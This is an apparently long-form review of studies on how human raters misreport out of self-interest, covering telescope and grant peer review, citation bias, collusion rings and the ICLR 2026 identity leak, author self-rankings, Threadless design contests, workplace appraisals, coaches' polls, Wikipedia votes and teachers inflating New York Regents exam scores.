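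The panels are also an imperfect comparison. Some panel members had proposals in the same round, so not all of them were disinterested. ALMA began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it introduced distributed review, and this anonymity may have made reviewers more honest or less.

Reviewers at ALMA sincerely disagree so often that their disagreement would hide a good deal of sabotage. About 26% of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, mention that four applicants suspected a reviewer had accidentally submitted a ranking in reverse order. The observatory checked and found that all four rankings were correct as submitted.

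ALMA's rules may tempt reviewers to be lazy more than to sabotage other proposals. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the observatory cancels that reviewer's own proposal. In 2021 reviewers completed 1,492 of the 1,497 sets on time. But a reviewer can also avoid the penalty by ranking ten proposals after a glance at the titles, which takes much less work than reading them carefully. Raters who work for pay have a similar motive. When ALMA later asked reviewers to judge one another's written comments, they rated 10% as low quality, although inexperience or lack of time can also lead to poor comments.

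Merrifield and Saari proposed distributed review for telescopes in 2009. To discourage careless reviewing, they suggested boosting a reviewer's own proposal if the reviewer's ranking was close to the final consensus. Donovan Meyer and colleagues object that this could penalise honest differences of opinion. It would also give a reviewer with an unusual view a reason to hide it and guess what the others will say.

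*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes an earlier trial in which volunteers ranked one another's proposals and the regular committee graded the same proposals separately. The volunteers' three lowest-ranked proposals were also at the bottom of the committee's list, and the committee ranked their top two third and fourth. The trial covered only nine proposals, so it shows little except that the volunteers didn't rank the best work at the bottom.

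Research grants are a harder test because a grant can greatly advance a researcher's career. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a trial by the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. The foundation received 140 proposals for interdisciplinary projects and had 323 applicants review four or five each. A conventional panel judged the same proposals. The applicants selected ten proposals through their scores and the panel selected 11, but only three were on both lists.

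Sabotage could explain some of this disagreement, but chance explains much of it. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only five or six of the ten winners kept their place. Differences between reviewers accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for about 9%. The applicants and the panel did agree to some extent, since two random selections would have shared less than one proposal on average.

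Tom Stafford writes in his newsletter that his research team found no evidence of strategic behaviour and saw many reviewers give rivals the highest scores. In *Distributed Peer Review*, he argues that to game the system, reviewers must be willing to cheat, have a chance of success, and know how to do it. He thinks most applicants acted in good faith and none knew enough to benefit from cheating. Unlike the players whom Stelmakh, Shah and Singh told to manipulate rankings, the applicants couldn't see what their own submission was worth or which rivals were close to it.

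The foundation also reduced the benefit of cheating by excluding outlying scores from each proposal's average. With about ten reviews per proposal, a single zero would probably have had no effect. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) suggests also splitting applicants into two pools that review only each other's proposals, much like the safeguard that Xu and colleagues designed for conferences. This removes the incentive to cheat only if each pool has its own budget.

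This trial showed no detectable gaming, which is encouraging, but reviewers disagreed so much that moderate sabotage would have been hard to find, and removing outliers would not have eliminated it.

### Reviewers who find themselves in the bibliography

Reviewers can also benefit when a paper that cites their work gets published, because universities consider citations when they hire and promote researchers. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether being cited affected reviewers' scores at ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. The analysis covered 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers.

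A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because good papers may have longer bibliographies and experts are more likely to be in them. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore used only papers that had at least one reviewer whom the paper cited and one whom it didn't. Their main model was

$$\text{score} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\text{quality} + \alpha_2\,\text{expertise} + \alpha_3\,\text{preference} + \alpha_4\,\text{seniority} + \alpha^{*}\,\text{citation} + \text{noise}$$

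where preference is how much the reviewer wanted to review the paper, and citation is 1 if the paper cites the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can observe a paper's quality directly, but it is the same for all of the paper's reviewers, so subtracting one reviewer's score from another's removes it. The remaining quantity of interest is $\alpha^{*}$, the number of points that a citation adds.

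For ICML, the researchers also matched cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper who had similar expertise, preferences and seniority. This method makes fewer assumptions but leaves much less data.

| Analysis | Papers | Scale | Points added by a citation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, model | 283 | 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, model | 1,031 | 1 to 6 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
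| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 60 | 1 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.73 |

An effect of 0.23 would result if roughly one in four cited reviewers added a whole point to their score. Stelmakh and colleagues calculate that one extra point from one reviewer improves a paper's position by 11% on average, so citing a reviewer would improve it by about 2.5%. An author who can guess who the reviewers will be could get this modest benefit with little effort.

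Some of the difference could be legitimate. Reviewers are quick to notice when a paper ignores their own relevant work, and may be right to lower its score. Stelmakh and colleagues removed such cases from two of the analyses, but not from the large ICML analysis, where they estimate that about 5% of uncited reviewers had a valid complaint. Cited reviewers may also differ from uncited ones in ways the conferences didn't record.

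Even if reviewers give higher scores to papers that cite their work, they aren't necessarily misreporting. People tend to think well of research that builds on their own, so a reviewer may sincerely find such a paper more important. Stelmakh and colleagues stress that the bias may be unconscious.

Demands for citations are sometimes harder to excuse. In a survey of 220 researchers at an American institute of environmental health, 22.7% said that a reviewer had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own publications. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so some of these researchers may have guessed wrongly who the reviewer was. In a better-documented case, an editor at the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* asked authors to add an average of 35 citations per paper, 90% of them to the editor's own work. Telling authors that they need a citation when they don't is strategic misreporting,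 but the editor's case is extreme and doesn't show how common such misreporting is.

### Self-serving ratings with nothing to gain

Ratings can reflect self-interest even when they bring the rater no benefit. At NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers, and these ratings had no consequences.

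The researchers looked for pairs of reviews of the same paper in which one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. They kept a pair only if the two reviews were similar in length and people other than the authors had rated them within one point of each other. In the 418 remaining pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 7, and preferred it 82% of the time, counting ties as half. Other evaluators' ratings were not strongly linked to how favourable a review was.

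Authors more likely gave negative reviews low ratings because they found criticism of their own work unconvincing than because they spotted real errors that outsiders missed. They know their papers better than anyone, but they should then also have noticed when a positive review praised the paper for the wrong reasons. A few may have knowingly rated a review too low out of annoyance, though *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* offers no evidence on this.

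A self-serving gap in ratings is not enough to establish strategic misreporting. The 1.4-point gap appeared even though NeurIPS did not reward authors for these ratings, and it would have looked like strong evidence of strategy if NeurIPS had. Researchers also need to show that the gap grows when raters have more to gain, as Balietti and colleagues did with their exhibition game. The citation study can't show this because it didn't vary how much a cited reviewer stood to gain.

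### Collusion rings

Collusion rings are clearer evidence that reviewers misreport on purpose. In a ring, researchers secretly agree to review one another's papers and praise them whatever their quality. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* describes how this works and cites reports of it from 2020 and 2021. Many conferences ask reviewers which papers they would like to review and consider their answers when assigning papers. Even when authors' names are hidden, members of a ring can tell one another which papers are theirs, ask to review those papers, and give them high scores.

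At a large conference, a dishonest reviewer gains far more from trading high scores with other reviewers than from sabotaging rivals. A reviewer who marks down four rival papers moves their own paper up by at most four places. An extra point from a friendly reviewer could move it up by hundreds of places at a conference the size of ICML 2020, which had 4,991 submissions. A comparison of reviewers with and without papers of their own could miss both kinds of dishonesty, because the high scores that colluding reviewers give one another would partly offset any low scores that others give to sabotage rivals.

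On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that manages its reviews, had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions). OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and circulated them online. Someone, perhaps the same person, also posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

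ICLR soon heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. Its investigation also found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. Even a reviewer with no competing paper could raise a score for a bribe, which is a pay motive, or out of fear, which is a relationship motive.

The organisers froze the discussion between authors and reviewers and gave each paper a new area chair. Because people might have known about the bug since 11 November, the organisers also restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period. This removed any changes that reviewers had made under pressure, but also any they had made because an author had answered their criticism well. The new area chairs then had to judge from the written discussion how each case would have turned out. ICLR later banned community members who had taken part in misconduct,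 and it rejected their papers.

We can't tell from the collusion rings or the ICLR case how common misreporting is. In its retrospective, ICLR says that many of the reported cases came from outside its community, but doesn't say how many there were or how many reviewers gave in. Successful collusion is probably also underreported, since a reviewer who refuses a bribe may report it, while one who accepts has every reason to keep quiet. But the leak created opportunities that reviewers and authors don't normally have, so the number of attempts that followed may be a poor guide to an ordinary year.

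The acceptance decisions at ICLR don't settle the question either. The organisers found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years. This suggests that the new area chairs coped well, but they used reviews from before the discussion period, and any ring that had formed earlier would already have affected those reviews.

### Authors who rank their own papers

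Authors have a reason to exaggerate the quality of their work, but they also know it better than reviewers do. One way to use this knowledge is to ask authors with several submissions to rank them, since an author can't rank every paper first.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at ICML 2023 in which 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions, 2,592 papers in total, just after the submission deadline. The rankings had no effect on acceptance. Over the following 16 months, papers that their authors had ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as papers ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who had ranked them first.

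The rankings also predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Among authors with several accepted papers, the papers they ranked highest averaged 27 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 14, whereas the papers with the highest and lowest final review scores averaged 26 and 18. Authors may have promoted their favourite papers more, which would raise citations without showing better judgement, but the result held after Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared online.

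This is compatible with the NeurIPS finding that authors rate reviews in a self-serving way, because an author who overrates all their papers can still rank them correctly.

The Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, uses such rankings to correct review scores. If an author ranks $n$ papers from best to worst and reviewers give them average scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the mechanism finds corrected scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that

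$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n$$

The method changes the scores as little as possible to make them match the author's ranking of the papers. If reviewers give 5 to the paper the author ranks higher and 6 to the other, both scores become 5.5. If the scores already match the author's ranking, they stay the same.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that scores corrected in this way at ICML 2023 were closer to the expected review score than the raw scores were. The benefit depends on how many papers an author has on their list. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the average squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors with 17.

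Weijie Su showed that authors do best by ranking their own papers honestly, under certain assumptions about what they want. The *Rejoinder* responds to several researchers who doubt that those assumptions would hold if the rankings mattered. Suppose a conference accepts every paper with a corrected score of at least 6, and an author has one paper that reviewers score 7 and another that they score 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and the conference accepts only the better paper. If the author falsely ranks the weaker paper first, both corrected scores become 6 and the conference accepts both papers.

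Authors may also care about some papers more than others. The critics suggest that researchers might favour papers on which they are first author, and that a lab head might favour a paper by a student who is about to graduate. Longer lists could become valuable, which would encourage people to submit extra papers just to influence the ranking.

Su and colleagues agree that this concern is valid, but reply that few conferences apply a strict cut-off. They propose using the corrected scores mainly to tell area chairs which papers need another look. An author would then gain less from a false ranking and find it harder to predict the result.

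The 2023 data can't settle the disagreement, since the authors had no reason to lie. ICML 2026, which received 26,600 valid submissions, is the first conference where the rankings affect decisions. Its organisers are using corrected scores and running a randomised experiment on how the length of a ranking affects the outcome. In May 2026, Su and colleagues expected to report findings later in the year. Honest rankings in the first year wouldn't prove that the method is safe. Some critics point out that conferences recur every year, so authors who are honest at first may learn from experience how to game the rankings.

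## Evidence from contests and workplaces where rivals rate each other

Reviewers who have a competing paper usually differ from those who don't in more than their incentives. Regular contests allow a cleaner comparison because the same person may enter one week and only rate the next.

The T-shirt company Threadless has run weekly design contests since 2001. Designers upload their work, and for seven days the site's members rate it from 0 to 5 stars. The ratings are anonymous, and nobody outside the company sees an entry's average until voting closes. Threadless then usually prints three to six of the top-rated designs. Each winner receives a cash prize and has their name printed on the shirts. Designers may rate their rivals' entries and their own.

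Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million of these ratings from 2001 to 2011. About 75,000 designers gave them to 154,000 entries in 511 contests.

### The same designer with and without an entry

On average, a designer rated other people's work in nine contests but entered only one or two. Riedl and colleagues could therefore compare each designer's ratings in weeks when they had an entry with their ratings in weeks when they didn't. They could also compare ratings of the same entry by designers who were competing that week and designers who weren't. Both groups knew the craft, since the non-competing raters were also designers rather than ordinary customers.

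Their main model combines the two comparisons:

$$\text{zero}_{ij} = \beta_1\,\text{competing}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{own}_{ij} + \alpha_i + \alpha_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\text{zero}_{ij}$ is 1 if designer $i$ gives entry $j$ no stars, $\text{competing}_{ij}$ is 1 if the designer has an entry in the same contest, and $\text{own}_{ij}$ is 1 if entry $j$ is the designer's own. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for how readily the designer gives zeros in general, and $\alpha_j$ for how many zeros the entry gets from everyone. A harsh critic therefore doesn't look like a saboteur unless they become harsher when they compete. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

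On average, competing made designers slightly more generous. They gave rivals 0.024 stars more than they would have if they had not entered, and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a zero. These averages combine leniency towards weak designers with sabotage of strong ones.

### Who marks down whom

Riedl and colleagues measured a designer's skill by the average score of the designer's previous entries, which was about 2.3 stars for the typical designer. The table uses the researchers' estimates to show by how many percentage points competing changes the chance that a designer gives a rival zero stars.

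| Rater's skill | Rival's skill: 1 | Rival's skill: 2 | Rival's skill: 3 | Rival's skill: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −2.1 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −0.9 | +1.0 | +2.9 |
| 3 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +5.3 |

Competition between two designers who average 3 stars produces about one extra zero-star rating in every 45 ratings. Among the very best designers, the increase reaches about 6 percentage points. The largest figures are the least certain, because few designers average more than 3.5 stars and the model assumes that the effect rises linearly with skill. The figures exclude milder sabotage.

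A simple model of contests explains why skill should matter. Suppose an entry's ratings add up to $v_i$, all the ratings in the contest add up to $S$, and the entry's chance of winning is $v_i/S$. A designer who gives a zero to a rival who deserves $b$ stars removes $b$ from the total. The designer's own chance of winning then rises by

$$\frac{v_i}{S-b} - \frac{v_i}{S} = \frac{v_i\,b}{S(S-b)}$$

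This gain is larger when the designer's own entry is strong (a high $v_i$) and when the rival's entry is strong (a high $b$). Weak designers gain little from sabotage, because most of the benefit goes to designers already ahead of them. They can gain more from self-promotion, since a designer who deserves 1 star can add four stars to their own total, while one who deserves 4 can add only one.

Participants could have given every rival a zero with a few clicks, and nobody in the community would have known who did it. The actual increases were much smaller than if they had done so, which fits the laboratory evidence on lying.

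Old grudges could also explain low ratings. To check, Riedl and colleagues looked at pairs of designers who had rated each other's work at least ten times, and compared the ratings they gave each other when competing and when not. Skilled raters still gave more zeros when they competed, but the link with the rival's skill fell from 1.9 percentage points per star to 0.2. The evidence that skilled designers rate more harshly when competing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they single out skilled rivals, at least among designers who often rate each other.

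Designers also choose when to compete. Someone who has just spent weeks on a design may look at other good designs more critically, without intending to cheat. The comparison accounts for the rater's general harshness and the quality of the entry, but not for a change in the rater's honest standards.

### A larger prize and an early cut-off

In July 2005, Threadless doubled its weekly prize from $500 to $1,000. It announced the increase on the day it took effect, so designers couldn't hold back their best work in anticipation. Riedl and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the six months after. If competing designers marked rivals down in order to win, they should have done so more when winning paid more.

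Competing designers became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a rival zero stars, relative to designers who weren't competing. The entries improved over the same period, with the average rating from non-competing designers rising from 1.18 to 1.39, so poorer work doesn't explain the extra zeros.

Even so, the average competing designer remained lenient. Competing reduced the likelihood of giving a zero by 3.7 percentage points before the prize increase and by 1.5 percentage points after it. The larger prize mainly made designers less generous, though some may have switched to sabotage.

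The other change had come less than three months earlier, in April, when Threadless began to remove entries early if they averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings. This made a zero more damaging to a weak entry. The "before" period for the prize increase therefore includes weeks both with and without the cut-off. However, the cut-off probably didn't cause the rise in zeros. When Riedl and colleagues tested a false date four weeks before the prize increase, they found a small fall in zeros.

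They used the cut-off itself to study how designers rated their own work. Of the designers who had an entry and rated at least some rivals, 86% also rated themselves. Of those self-ratings, 97% were five stars, while the average rating from other people was 1.8. Players in the Gothenburg laboratory were much more modest about their own work.

Designers may sincerely overrate their own work, but overconfidence alone gives them no reason to rate it at a particular time. Before the cut-off was introduced, the typical self-rating came after 43% of an entry's ratings, compared with 25% afterwards. An early self-rating of five could keep an entry in the contest, but only in a narrow range of cases. With 99 other ratings, it would save the entry only if the others averaged between about 1.46 and 1.5.

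The change in timing shows that many designers thought about the effect of their vote. They may still have believed their ratings, because a designer who thinks their work deserves five stars also has a reason to vote early. Designers may also have seen a self-rating as a vote for themselves rather than a judgement of their work, since nearly all of them gave the same rating. The Threadless data are much better evidence of self-interested voting than of deliberate lying about one's own work.

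The designers who promoted themselves also tended to give rivals zeros more often, by about 3 percentage points. Riedl and colleagues conclude that most people use the two tactics together. However, that comparison is between different people, so it may partly reflect that some are harsher raters than others. Designers who rated their own work in only some contests gave slightly fewer zeros in those contests than in the others.

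### How a few extra zeros change the winner

A typical Threadless entry received about 250 ratings, roughly 50 of them from competing designers. If an entry deserves 3.5 stars and competition raises the chance of a zero by 4 percentage points, about two of those 50 designers will give it a zero instead of 3.5. The entry loses seven stars in total, which lowers its average by about 0.03.

A difference of 0.03 stars can decide a contest when the top two entries are nearly tied, but not when one leads by half a star. A typical contest had about 300 entries, so near-ties at the top are likely. Some of the damage cancels out because saboteurs mark down several leading entries. Self-promotion cancels out even more, since nearly every contestant adds a single five-star rating to their own total.

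Riedl and colleagues estimated the effect on real contests by removing ratings and ranking the entries again. Removing self-ratings changed the top entry in 1.4% of contests and at least one of the top three places in 5.5%. Removing all ratings from competing designers changed the top entry in 12% of contests and the top three in 48%. They attribute these larger changes to sabotage but describe them as an upper limit, because the calculation also removes self-ratings and competitors' honest ratings.

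Removing a fifth of the ratings would change some results even if every rater were honest. Riedl and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, this time removing the same number of ratings by randomly chosen people.

| Ratings removed | Top entry changes, all contests | Top entry changes, close contests |
|---|---|---|
| Those from competing designers | 12% | 25% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 10.7% | 13.8% |

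The difference between the rows is a better guide to the harm than the 12% alone. It is about one percentage point across all contests and 11 points in close ones. Some of these changes wouldn't have affected who got paid, since Threadless chose several winners from the leading designs and didn't have to choose the top one.

Sabotage may also affect who stays in the community. Designers who received unusually many suspicious zeros (one standard deviation above the average) were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest if they were among the least skilled fifth, but about 12% more likely if they were among the most skilled fifth. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers enjoy fierce competition. If so, contests like these may gradually fill with the people most inclined to sabotage. These figures depend on the model's estimate of which zeros were undeserved, because nobody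 could observe sabotage directly.

### Colleagues who want the same promotion

Unlike Threadless designers, who mostly compete with strangers, raters in an office know one another and may have to work together for years. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied 153 employees of a professional services firm in China from 2010 to 2014. Each year, employees rated themselves and everyone else in their department from 0 to 10 on 30 aspects of performance. The firm told them their ratings would be anonymous.

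To be promoted under the firm's guidelines, an employee had to be rated in the top half of the department's employees at the same rank and meet objective requirements for attendance, academic qualifications, project experience and length of service. Colleagues of the same rank were therefore direct rivals, and one who had met the objective requirements was a more immediate threat than one who hadn't.

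Huang and colleagues used this difference to look for strategy. Their regression was

$$R_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Peer}_{ijt} + \beta_2\,\text{Qual}_{jt} + \beta_3\,(\text{Peer}_{ijt}\times\text{Qual}_{jt}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $R_{ijt}$ is the rating that employee $i$ gives employee $j$ in year $t$. Peer is 1 if the two have the same rank, and Qual is 1 if $j$ has met the objective requirements. The controls account for lasting differences between the people rated, as well as for rank, department and year.

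A negative $\beta_3$ means that meeting the requirements raises an employee's ratings from direct rivals less than it raises ratings from other people. If colleagues of the same rank were simply harsher than other raters toward qualified and unqualified people alike, the difference would appear in $\beta_1$, and $\beta_3$ would be zero.

The estimates were 0.436 for $\beta_1$, 0.165 for $\beta_2$ and −0.493 for $\beta_3$. The table shows the implied ratings, in points above the rating that an unqualified employee receives from someone of a different rank.

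| Employee being rated | Rater of a different rank | Rater of the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Has not met the requirements | 0 | +0.436 |
| Has met the requirements | +0.165 | +0.108 |

Meeting the requirements raised an employee's ratings from other ranks by 0.165 points and lowered their ratings from direct rivals by 0.328. One rival in six taking off two points would cause a drop of that size. Rivals still rated qualified colleagues about as highly as other raters did. The distortion came mostly from their generosity to colleagues who hadn't qualified, which left the qualified ones lower in the ranking.

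Huang and colleagues suggest that the generosity toward unqualified colleagues may have helped to disguise the sabotage. Self-interest otherwise explains the generosity poorly, because an unqualified colleague could still push the rater out of the top half. Judging by the firm's promotion records, a high rating could also partly make up for missing requirements, so overrating a colleague carried some risk. Friendship or sympathy may explain the extra points better than strategy does.

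The lower ratings for qualified colleagues could also have an innocent cause. Length of service was one of the requirements, so some qualified employees had probably spent a long time at the same rank. Close colleagues may have sincerely thought these employees should be doing better, while junior staff may have respected their experience. Unlike the Threadless analysis, the regression also doesn't control for how harshly each rater usually scores people. If the rivals of qualified employees were stricter raters in general, their strictness would look like strategy in the results.

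Two further comparisons support the suspicion that employees rated strategically, but don't prove it. Ratings from department heads, who weren't competing for the same promotions, agreed much more closely with those from other ranks (a correlation of 0.83) than with those from direct rivals (0.52). Employees' ratings of themselves would also have placed them, on average, 6.5 percentile points above their actual rank. That gap is small compared with the five stars that Threadless designers gave themselves, and ordinary overconfidence could explain it.

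The rivals' ratings had little influence on the final results. The average rating from other ranks correlated at 0.98 with the overall average, mainly because rivals supplied a small part of the overall average. When Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without the rivals' ratings, the average employee's chance of promotion barely changed, but that average is not very informative because one person's rise in the ranking is another's fall. Individual chances changed more, with a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points, though removing any group of raters would have changed them somewhat.

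### Football coaches who vote on their own teams

In the *USA Today* Coaches Poll, head coaches rank the 25 best American college football teams, and they may include their own. The coaches have money and reputation at stake, because a team's position can affect its standing and its university's income. Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, compared coaches' votes from 2005 to 2010 with computer rankings, which are not subject to these incentives.

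Coaches ranked their own teams too favourably, and did so more when they stood to gain more money. This suggests that some of the bias was strategic, because pride or inside knowledge could lead a coach to rank their own team highly but shouldn't have more effect when the payment is larger.

Coaches also favoured other teams whose success would bring more money to the coach's own university. This is harder to explain by pride, because the coach has no part in those teams' achievements. Unconscious bias could still contribute, since a coach who hopes a team will do well may come to believe it is good.

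Some of the favouritism had no direct financial reward. After accounting for payments, Kotchen and Potoski found that coaches ranked their own teams higher, along with others in the same conference (the league in which a team plays most of its games). Coaches also ranked teams they had beaten higher, which made their own victories look more impressive. A rater who can't safely raise their own score further may therefore raise the scores of people whose success reflects well on them.

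### Wikipedia, where everyone can see the votes

Wikipedia's members choose the site's administrators in public. According to Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia Requests for Adminship (with text)*, a dataset of 198,275 votes from 2003 to 2013, any member may support a candidate, oppose them or cast a neutral vote. Anyone can look up a member's past votes, so a member who hopes to become an administrator has to consider how their votes will look to the people who later vote on them.

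Klapper, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024), in *Peer Evaluations*, used voting records and interviews to study voters who would later be candidates themselves. They argue that these voters want to appear engaged and demanding, but also fear retaliation from anyone they offend. Opposing a candidate can help them make that impression, but it can also provoke retaliation.

*Individuals less likely to evaluate peers negatively if facing evaluation themselves* (2024), from ESMT Berlin, the business school where Dahlander works, reports that members who would soon be candidates took part in more votes than usual but avoided votes where they might offend someone or decide the result. They mostly opposed inactive members, who were unlikely to retaliate, and candidates whose success or failure was already clear. The researchers found no sign that these future candidates supported active members in the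 hope of getting support in return.

The tactic seems to have worked, since members who followed it received more favourable votes and were more likely to become administrators. However, tactful people may be more popular whether or not they plan their votes.

Much of this behaviour is silence rather than strategic misreporting. Someone who opposes only inactive candidates may mean every vote. The public record is still misleading, because it omits many sincere objections to active members when they would matter most. An organiser who checked only whether each vote was honest would miss this problem.

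### Anonymity, stakes and the closeness of the rival

On Threadless, negative ratings went to the strongest competitors, while on Wikipedia they went to people who could do little to retaliate. Riedl and colleagues attribute the difference to competition and secrecy. An anonymous designer can mark down a powerful rival without fear of revenge, but a Wikipedia member who opposes a well-connected candidate may face it.

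The two sites also reward different things, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Threadless designers compete for a few prizes each week, so they benefit when a rival loses. On Wikipedia, a member gains nothing directly when another candidate fails. If Threadless published its ratings, designers might sabotage less, or they might exchange high scores with friends, misreporting to maintain relationships rather than to win.

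Higher stakes increased self-interested rating both at Threadless and among football coaches, but the amount at stake had little effect in the die-roll experiments. One difference is that participants in those experiments could always increase their pay by lying. A designer or coach gains only if a false rating changes a result, and may not bother to give one when the prize is small.

Misreporting was strongest where the rater had a realistic chance of winning and the person they rated could prevent it. Weak designers at Threadless were mostly kind to one another, even though they competed for the same money as strong ones. Employees in the Chinese firm were also generous to same-rank colleagues who hadn't yet qualified.

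## Inflated grades, staff appraisals and marketplace ratings

Teachers, managers and customers rarely compete with the people they rate, so they gain little by marking anyone down, but they often have reasons to mark people up. A low grade can bring a complaint, a poor appraisal can damage a working relationship, and a bad review can cost a stranger their income. When these raters misreport, they are usually too lenient, most often because they want to protect a relationship.

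High ratings alone don't prove leniency. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) reports that the average grade at American colleges rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to about 3.0 in 2006, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Some of that rise could reflect better students or better teaching. Rating inflation is the part that better work doesn't explain, and it can happen even if no rater misreports.

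### How ratings can rise without anyone lying

Suppose a strict course and a lenient course have 100 students each. The strict instructor gives an A to 30% of students and the lenient one to 60%, so 45% of all the grades are A's. The next year, 40 typical students switch from the strict course to the lenient one, and 51% of the grades are A's even though both instructors keep the same standards.

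Something similar seems to have happened at Cornell University, which decided in 1996 to publish the median grade in every course. Butcher and colleagues cite research by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, who found that more students then chose leniently graded courses, and that this sped up grade inflation.

Ratings can also rise because the meaning of the scale changes. Suppose clients on a freelancing site usually give 4.0 stars for an ordinary job, and each year's clients, to be kind, add a tenth of a star to the usual rating. After eight years an ordinary job gets 4.8 stars, although no client ever departed from the usual rating by more than a tenth of a star. A new client who gives an ordinary job 4.8 because that is now the usual rating hasn't misreported.

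Once ratings have become inflated, using the scale in the old way can do harm. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, note that an average of 4.6 out of 5 puts an Uber driver at risk of losing access to the app. A passenger who gives a good ride four stars, taking four out of five to mean "good", pulls the driver's average towards that threshold. For a passenger who knows this, five stars may be the most accurate rating for a ride that was merely fine.

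Whether a high rating is sincere therefore depends on what the rater takes it to mean. An instructor who gives an A for satisfactory work is misreporting if they believe an A stands for extraordinary work, but not if they believe it now stands for satisfactory work. To distinguish inflation from better work, researchers look for something that could change the ratings but not the work, such as a pass mark, a new grading rule, or a promise that the person rated will never see the rating.

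### The missing near-failures in New York

Students at public high schools in New York had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The pass mark was 65 out of 100, or 55 for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, which usually included essays or other open questions as well as multiple choice. In mathematics and science, teachers had to mark an exam a second time if it scored between 60 and 64.

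In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2003 and 2010. Unusually few scores fell just below 55 and 65, and unusually many fell at or just above them. Honest marking should produce a fairly smooth spread, with about as many 64s as 65s. Students couldn't aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores.

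To estimate how many exams teachers had pushed over the line, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores further away and used it to predict the scores near each pass mark. If $F_s$ is the actual share of exams with score $s$ and $\hat F_s$ is the predicted share, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{s\ \text{just below}}(\hat F_s - F_s) + \sum_{s\ \text{at or just above}}(F_s - \hat F_s)\right]$$

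The first sum is the number of missing near-failures, and the second is the surplus of narrow passes. The two should be equal if teachers moved exams from one group to the other, and they were close. By this estimate, teachers lifted 5.7% of all exams over a pass mark, or 43.9% of the exams that would otherwise have fallen just short.

If the compulsory second marking had simply corrected errors, some exams would have dropped below 60 and others would have risen well above 65. Dee and colleagues found neither pattern. In mathematics and science, where teachers could award single points, almost all of the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65.

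One chemistry exam from June 2001, made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, also had too many scores at the pass marks, though the surplus was smaller than on similar exams with open questions. A teacher can sincerely decide that an essay deserves another point, but can't easily change their mind about whether a student chose B or C. State tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally, and they showed no such surplus.

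These exam results are some of the best evidence that raters misreport on purpose, but they cover only scores near a pass mark. If teachers gave every student a few points too many, the whole score distribution would shift and the method would not detect the inflation.

### Why the teachers did it

New York's teachers had several possible selfish reasons to inflate scores. The state and the city judged schools partly by their Regents results. In an experiment from 2007 to 2010, the city also offered randomly chosen schools up to $3,000 per unionized staff member for meeting targets that partly depended on pass rates. The table compares the share of near-failures that teachers lifted to a pass under more and less pressure.

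| Source of pressure | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| School accountability systems (after and before they began) | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Federal progress target (missed or met the year before) | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| City's grade for the school (D or F, or A or B) | 43.4% | 42.1% |
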